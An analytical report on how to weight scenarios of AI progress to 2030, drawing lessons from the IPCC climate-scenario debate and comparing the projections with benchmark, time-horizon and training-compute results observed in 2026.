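This threshold is very demanding. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, roughly the past rate, it grew about 11-million-fold over the six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow 3,375-fold (15³) each year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms would need to become 675 times as efficient every year. Doubling the pace, as METR later estimated for Anthropic, would mean 225-fold growth a year, which is far short of the threshold.

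The experts and the superforecasters both thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after initial training were the part most likely to speed up.

METR confirms that the 18% quoted for a world in which AI systems outperform researchers on month-long projects is the superforecasters' median. The experts' median barely moved under the same condition, to 20.5%. Perhaps the experts already expected such systems, or thought that other things hold research back. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' estimates, 8% for a threefold pace overall and 18% if such systems exist, could put the chance of such systems at no more than 44% (8 / 18), because a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 8%.

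Hypothetical scores above human level on day-long research tasks hardly mattered to either group, because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027. Asked to suppose that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the AI experts thought a threefold pace more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The 20% and the 8% refer to a different event from the "progress accelerates" path, so they aren't estimates of that path's probability. The survey's deadline is earlier. Its two-year period had to end before 2029 and therefore begin by January 2027, so an acceleration that starts in 2028 doesn't count. Progress could also reach human level by 2030 at less than three times the old pace. Both differences suggest that the path is more likely than the survey event, but a tripled pace might not produce human-level AI.

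The survey also asked about consequences, and participants disagreed more about those. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Some participants had also understood the central terms differently. Most experts took a threefold pace to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on that. So even if everyone agreed on the probability of the fastest path, governments would still face a dispute about its effects.

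### Can surveys supply the weights?

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to its larger panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one round, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the panel gave timelines for a scenario of "rapid AI progress". Forecasters can therefore give numbers for scenarios of this kind, though it's less clear how useful those numbers are.

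The wording of a question can distort the probabilities people give. According to the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised a report after readers found a mistake in how it had framed one question. The mistake involved a "metaprediction", in which people predict what others will say. If a panellist is sure that a quarter of the panel will later describe progress as rapid, that doesn't mean the panellist sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, but a reader who saw only the headline number would not notice the difference.

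There is also little evidence on whether anybody can forecast AI five years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its earlier tournament in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and says it will learn how short-run accuracy relates to medium-run accuracy only as questions about 2030 resolve. Forecasters with a good record over one year therefore may or may not do well over five.

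The serious worry about false precision is that people repeat numbers without their caveats, as they have with the report's 125-fold figure for compute. If the executive summary gave "accelerates" a 12% chance, ministries would quote that figure and few would ask how many people had produced it. Planners might also neglect a path with a low probability, even if it would do the most damage.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

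Climate scientists argued a generation earlier about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a large set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and gave none of them a probability. According to the IPCC, some uncertainty comes from things that researchers leave out because they don't know about them, and nobody can quantify this uncertainty even in principle.

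Climate models using these scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, so the new range attracted attention, and nobody could say how likely 5.8°C was. According to a later summary by the IPCC (2007), the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that leaving out probabilities would cause confusion, because users would choose scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely.

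The second prediction came true within months. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, Wigley and Raper tried to supply the missing probabilities. They combined 35 emissions scenarios with 25 values for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and five values for each of three other factors, which took 109,375 simulations. They estimated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming, with only a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C. But the scenarios report had said that there was "no single most likely" scenario, so they gave all 35 the same weight.

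They acknowledged this and wrote that the assumption needed further study. Still, their 0.6% depends partly on how many high-emission scenarios the IPCC happened to include. Ten more would have raised the figure even if the outlook for the climate had stayed the same.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) defended the IPCC's choice in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. Nakicenovic had co-edited the scenarios report. Others added that nobody could assign reliable probabilities to social and economic trends in the late 21st century. According to the IPCC, its lead authors also agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year forecast was widely accepted enough to pass review. The AI report's writers may have faced a similar difficulty, but they haven't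 said so.

The argument about distant social trends is weaker for AI in 2030 because the horizon is shorter. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, could put 80% intervals on how much compute the supply of power and chips would allow by then. Predicting abilities from compute is harder, because AI researchers have nothing as well tested as a climate model for doing it. The shorter horizon therefore helps less with assigning probabilities to the report's paths.

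According to the IPCC, Dessai and Hulme argued during the climate debate in 2004 that a single detailed scenario has practically no chance of coming true, because there are infinitely many possible futures. But if a scenario stands for a cluster of similar futures, people can judge that cluster more or less likely than another. This argument fits the AI paths especially well, because Hobbs and colleagues call them "broad scenario classes". It would therefore make sense to say that "slows" is, for example, three times as likely as "stalls", even without giving a probability for either.

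#### When the worst case became the baseline

Schneider also warned about arbitrary choices, and something similar happened with RCP8.5, the highest scenario in a later set. It assumes very heavy use of fossil fuels, and many people came to treat it as "business as usual". In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. Their proposal to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios met the old objection that best estimates would give decision-makers a false sense of certainty.

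An extreme scenario can be useful for testing models without being likely. Scientific American quotes the climate scientist Bob Kopp, who wants to know how models simulate a world 5°C warmer. Hausfather and Peters objected to using such a scenario as a policy baseline because starting from so much warming can make the cost of staying below 2°C look exorbitant to politicians.

In 2026, the researchers designing the next set of climate scenarios wrote that the emissions in the highest existing scenario "have become implausible", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons: actual emissions followed a middle path, renewable energy became cheap and grew faster than expected, and governments adopted some climate policy. Warming of more than 4°C remains possible, but President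 Trump greeted the change with "GOOD RIDDANCE", and a scientific update to one scenario quickly became an argument about the whole field.

Probabilities might not have prevented this, because experts can get them wrong too. Emily Ho (2019) compared experts' probabilities for future emissions with ones calculated from models. Ho suggests that the two may differ because experts consider more factors, but also because of groupthink and difficulty in grasping long-term processes. Still, a low published probability for the highest scenario would have made it harder to call that scenario business as usual.

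### Weights by omission

Leaving a path out also implies a judgement about how likely it is. The Government Office for Science, which advises the UK government on science, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, four months after the report. The paper describes estimates of likelihood as outside its scope, but its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Its three trajectories are that progress slows, continues or takes off, with no scenario in which it plateaus.

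In the slowest of the UK scenarios, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the middle one it matches most people at most such tasks, and in the fastest it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. None of the three includes a stall, which the report considers plausible, so British officials who use them won't plan for one. Omitting a stall gives it close to zero weight, without the explanation that an explicit probability of, say, 3% would have required.

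The number of scenarios doesn't indicate likelihood either. The Government Office for Science built the original UK set from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts chose a good set of tests by voting for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. The 2026 update keeps five scenarios, with two for slow progress, two for continued progress and one for take-off.

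A reader who treats the options in each document as equally likely will get a different chance of acceleration from each. It's 25% with the OECD's four paths, 33% with the three-way version in the report's executive summary, and 20% with the UK's five scenarios. The chance of a stall is 25% with the OECD's paths and zero with the UK's scenarios. These differences come only from how each document divides up the possible futures.

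The AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, does publish probabilities and dates, so outsiders can see when its forecasts change and later check how accurate they were. But such numbers change a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn changed a single input, for example, the median date for superhuman AI moved more than a year earlier. A government that had built a ten-year programme around the older date would have had good reason to regret it, although it could equally regret planning without a date.

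### Which decisions need weights?

The standard way to compare policies is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Smith and Stern (2011) accept that this doesn't work for climate policy when science can't supply the probabilities. But they argue that governments can still act rationally by managing risks, as long as they recognize that the risks are ambiguous.

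Governments can make some decisions without probabilities. Testing new AI models for dangerous abilities is cheap compared with most things governments do, and it's useful on every path, if only to show which one the world is on. A government can also check an existing plan against each path to see where it fails, which is the main use the Government Office for Science intends. If a hospital finds that its staffing plan fails only when AI can do month-long projects, it has learned something, however likely that is. Decisions that are easy to reverse don't depend much on probabilities either, since a government can correct them as evidence comes in.

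Plans that work on every path are expensive when the paths are this far apart. A country can't fully prepare both for AI that stays at its 2025 level and for AI that matches people at all cognitive work. To decide on large investments that take years and pay off on only some paths, it needs to estimate how likely each path is.

Suppose that a government considers building a power line for data centres. In this made-up case, it would lose €5 billion if AI progress stalls and €3 billion if it slows, but gain €3 billion if progress continues and €15 billion if it accelerates. The average result depends on the weights:

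| Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Gain of €2.5 billion |
| 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% | Gain of €1.5 billion |
| 15% | 45% | 35% | 5% | Loss of €0.3 billion |

An official who assumes, without saying so, that the paths are equally likely will build the line. One who accepts the probabilities in the bottom row should wait, but moving ten percentage points from "slows" to "accelerates" in that row would change the decision to building.

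Decision rules that work without probabilities don't avoid the problem. One common rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the government builds the line, it can lose at most €5 billion, but if it waits, it can miss a gain of €15 billion, so under this rule it should build. That result depends entirely on the fastest path, and it would be the same if that path had a one-in-a-thousand chance. Whoever decides which extremes to include therefore has great influence over the result.

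Officials will weight the paths anyway. Another part of the same IPCC (2007) assessment reports the argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques that help control known biases. It also cites the opposing view that under deep uncertainty, where people dispute even how the system works, experts' probabilities may misrepresent what is known. Both points apply to AI, but the first is more pressing for an official who has to sign a contract this year, and the second for a report that dozens of governments will quote.

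Many decisions need only a rough probability, because what matters is whether it is above or below a threshold. Suppose a safety measure costs €100 million and helps only if progress accelerates. If it would then prevent €10 billion of damage, it's worth buying at any probability above 1%. If it would prevent only €200 million, the probability has to exceed 50%. The pilot survey's estimates of 8% and 20% would both justify buying the measure in the first case and rejecting it in the second, even allowing for considerable error and for the difference between the survey event and the path. But if the measure would prevent €1 billion, the threshold is 10%, and the superforecasters' and experts' estimates would lead to opposite decisions. A government would then have a reason to pay for better forecasts.

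## How do the projections compare with what has been observed?

By December 2026, ten months after the report came out, AI capabilities had exceeded nearly every projection that could be checked, though training compute had probably not grown faster than projected. Few of the report's projections were for dates that early, but AI systems had already reached several milestones projected for 2027 to 2030.

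The table compares the dated statements with the results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by experts, superforecasters, company leaders and himself. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, revisited her forecasts for software tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the first official account of how much compute recent Claude models took.

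| Statement | Due | Result by December 2026 | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves 55% of FrontierMath problems (experts' median forecast) | 2027 | Reached early: 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| AI solves 75% of FrontierMath problems (experts' median forecast) | 2030 | Reached early: 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| AI completes software tasks lasting hours at 80% success (the report's projection) | 2027–2028 | Reached early: three hours in April 2026 | Todd |
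| The 50% time horizon levels off at 4.6 hours ("progress stalls") | 2030 | Already exceeded: about 12 hours in early 2026 | Cotra |
| The largest training runs grow fivefold a year | Each year to 2030 | Unknown | Kaplan |
| Training compute reaches 100 times that of 2023's largest models (2025 edition) | End of 2026 | Probably missed | Kaplan |
| Algorithms become 27 times as efficient as in 2023 (2025 edition) | End of 2026 | Probably reached, on indirect evidence | Kaplan |

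### Mathematics

AI systems reached the FrontierMath score that experts had predicted years earlier than they forecast. Todd, who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, was more optimistic than most of its members, but he expected a top score of only 32% by the end of 2026. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

FrontierMath problems vary in difficulty, so the comparison is fair only if the forecast and the result cover the same ones. Bengio and colleagues say the forecast was about the undergraduate-level problems, but Todd doesn't say which problems the 94% covers. He made his own forecast as a member of the institute's panel, so the question was probably the same. If the 94% includes harder problems, AI is further ahead of the forecast than the table suggests. The comparison would overstate AI's progress only if the experts were forecasting harder problems than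 those behind the 94%, which is unlikely given the report's description of the forecast.

Forecasts for programming were also too low. Todd expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, by the end of 2026, and AI systems reached 53% a year before that date. He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated scores as if they rose in a straight line, although a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

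Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give more weight to the experts' 20% probability of a threefold pace than to the superforecasters' 8%, though one 18-month period isn't enough to show who forecasts best. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

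Bengio and colleagues also listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things AI could not yet do. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd reports.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 papers of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. That month OpenAI's models also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can efficiently approximate the best solution to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*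 (Binder, 2026). A year earlier, the comparable news was OpenAI's announcement that ten obscure problems had been solved.

So this limit no longer holds. But mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof. It may be much harder for AI to come up with good new ideas in fields where nobody can quickly judge them. Epoch AI has already moved on to harder problems. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes a benchmark of 68 significant problems that were all unsolved in August 2026.

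### Software tasks

The report's projection for software has the 80% time horizon doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025 to three hours in the spring of 2027. AI systems reached three hours about a year earlier than that.

The OECD's four paths use the 50% horizon, which was 137 minutes for GPT-5. Cotra writes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours by January 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

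Faisal gives no success rate for the working-week projection, but it is probably 50%, because GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success would grow to about 41 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months for 15 months.

The next table shows the value of each path's curve in November 2026, again counting from October 2025, and when the curve would reach 40 hours.

| Path | 50% horizon in November 2026 | Date at which the curve reaches 40 hours |
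|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | Never |
| Slows | 7 hours | August 2029 |
| Continues | 8 hours | March 2028 |
| Accelerates | 9 hours | November 2027 |
| Measured | About 40 hours | By November 2026 |

The measured horizon is more than four times the horizon on the fastest path. Starting the curves in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, would raise the last three only to between 8 and 11 hours.

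The horizon had already been doubling about every four months since 2024, which is close to 3.6 months, so this lead doesn't show that progress is accelerating. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The results could therefore come from a steady pace that the OECD's seven-month average understated.

The long horizons are also rough estimates. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and the best models had solved most of its tests. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long many of these would take a person. It had also revised its task set in January, so the new figures aren't strictly comparable with GPT-5's 137 minutes.

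One known distortion in measured time horizons has little effect on the growth since GPT-5, because nearly all of that growth lies above 30 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progress through that range therefore looks faster than it is, and a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

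Bengio and colleagues also listed multi-day projects among the things AI could not do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Together with METR's results, this shows that AI can finish well-defined multi-day work. How often it succeeds on less well-defined projects is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about the faster paths is over the answer.

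### Training compute

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some of these advanced the frontier. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, and that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress.

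The largest training runs of 2025 used a little over 10²⁶ FLOP, so fivefold growth would bring the largest of 2026 to a little over 5 × 10²⁶. According to Kaplan, most of the new Claude models used less than a fifth of that. But the fivefold rate applies to the industry's largest runs, and some Claude models may have used more than most. A commenter under backslashN's post argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons, so the fivefold rate could still hold.

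The 2025 edition's projection for the end of 2026, a hundred times GPT-4's compute, is easier to judge. That is about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach it, the largest training run would have had to grow more than tenfold in a year, at least twice the report's annual rate. Some developer may have done this in secret, but it is much more likely that none did.

The same edition's projection of a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency looks more likely to hold. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used less than about five times GPT-4's compute, a modest increase compared with three years of progress at the frontier, so much of that progress must have come from better methods. This evidence is indirect, because measuring the gain would require matching a 2023 model's performance with as little compute as possible.

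#### What if compute no longer leads?

The report's central rates imply that effective compute grows 15-fold a year. To keep up with that trend without increasing its training compute, a company would have to make its algorithms 15 times as efficient each year, but the report's range for efficiency gains only goes up to sixfold. Anthropic's compute may have grown within the limit Kaplan gives, so its actual efficiency gain could be lower than 15-fold, but a projection that starts from the size of the largest training run would still have underestimated Anthropic's models.

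Part of the missing progress comes from training that the report's efficiency rate leaves out, because that rate measures only how well models predict text. Kaplan compares models' error in predicting text, or *loss*, with an index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

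Next-token prediction has also begun to improve faster, at least at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. On a fixed sample from the company's own codebase, the logarithm of their perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger runs, better methods or training data that resembles the sample more closely could each produce such a drop. The faster rate is also based on less than a year of models. OpenAI may have scaled up its compute while Anthropic relied more on algorithms, so one company's account can't show that compute has stopped mattering.

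Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his other remarks if researchers need compute mainly for experiments that lead to better algorithms. In that case, the useful quantity to project would be a company's total research compute. The report projects the size of the largest training run, which would be a poor substitute.

The small size of Anthropic's training runs also matters for regulation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss highly capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

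### Which paths still fit?

The "Progress stalls" path no longer matches what has been observed, at least as *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes it. Under its rule, the 50% horizon doubles once and then stays at 4.6 hours. Opus 4.5 was already slightly above that in January 2026, before the working paper came out. For Opus 4.6, even the low end of the 95% interval is above 4.6 hours, and the November figure is nearly nine times as high. Changes to METR's tasks could explain part of this gap, but hardly a factor of nine. The path also assumed that AI would stay roughly at its 2025 level in mathematics, which it clearly has not.

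Companies have made further progress with models they have not released. Kaplan's charts include three such models from Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Progress could still halt later. Hobbs and colleagues allow for futures outside their four paths, including rapid progress followed by a plateau. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for another year and then stopped, it would stay at about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A government planning for that outcome would learn little from the description of "progress stalls", because in that scenario AI still needs a lot of help with tasks that take a few hours.

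Such a halt could be deliberate. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports using shared measures for this, but warns that a limit based only on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

The "Progress slows" scenario allows little further growth in software. Its curve ends at 57 hours in mid-2030, only about half a doubling above the working-week figure for November 2026. Progress would have to almost plateau, taking three and a half years to achieve that growth. The scenario is still realistic for work that needs judgement.

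To reach the 585 hours of "progress continues", the horizon must double 3.9 more times in 43 months, or once every 11 months. Software would still follow this path if the pace fell to a third of the current one. Reaching the fastest path's endpoint of 90,000 hours would take 11 doublings, or one every 3.9 months, and the current pace would be enough for that. Task length in software has therefore become a poor way to tell these two paths apart. Which one AI follows depends on how broad its abilities become and whether it speeds up its own development.

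### Continuing or accelerating?

The AI Futures Project makes the most detailed case for acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, and attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Their individual estimates of the probability that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Such systems would exceed the cognitive abilities in the "progress accelerates" scenario two years early.

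They reached these dates by several routes:

- Extending the recent trend in research skill gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their forecasting model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027, and somewhat later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

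The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods extend a short recent trend and the model's result depends directly on METR's estimate. Self-reports have also been inaccurate before, as in METR's first trial of coding assistants.

The speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4% chance. They concluded that their model was wrong. But the estimate may instead be too high. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The estimate of 1.7 should carry some weight, but on its own it hardly justifies moving a forecast by a year or more.

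The group's forecasts have been good, though they have tended to be early. Its *AI 2027* scenario predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, according to a comment under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. AI systems reached three hours in April 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. A seven-month doubling time would have given only about one hour by April, so the scenario came much closer than the report did.

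#### Uneven ability

The case against acceleration rests on tasks whose results are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and member of the report's writing group, said he was not surprised. These results matter especially for acceleration because choosing what to test is a large part of research.

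OpenAI's internal figures are similarly uneven. Its agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

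In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses a general capability index to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares figures for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

A gap of this size is compatible with fast progress. Forty-fold is a little over five doublings, so if the horizon on real work grew as fast as the horizon on benchmarks, it would lag about 19 months behind. Naam argues that it grows much more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI reports that its agents are getting increasingly complex work. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve,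 the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay low.

Bengio and colleagues described AI as "jagged", good at some difficult tasks and bad at some simple ones, such as counting objects in an image. That description still fits. In the same month, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and METR reported that AI couldn't design a useful test.

AI's weak judgement about what research to pursue is the main obstacle to the "progress accelerates" scenario. AI can speed up research for a while by writing code and running experiments that people have chosen, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this already has a large effect. For the pace to keep rising after that, AI would have to make many of those choices itself. OpenAI writes that its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

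"Progress continues" therefore fits the evidence from 2026 with fewer assumptions, even though capabilities in software and mathematics are ahead of its projections. The case for "Progress accelerates" is much stronger than it was when the report came out. The clearest evidence for it would be progress speeding up further in 2027, along with AI designing experiments that researchers consider worth running.
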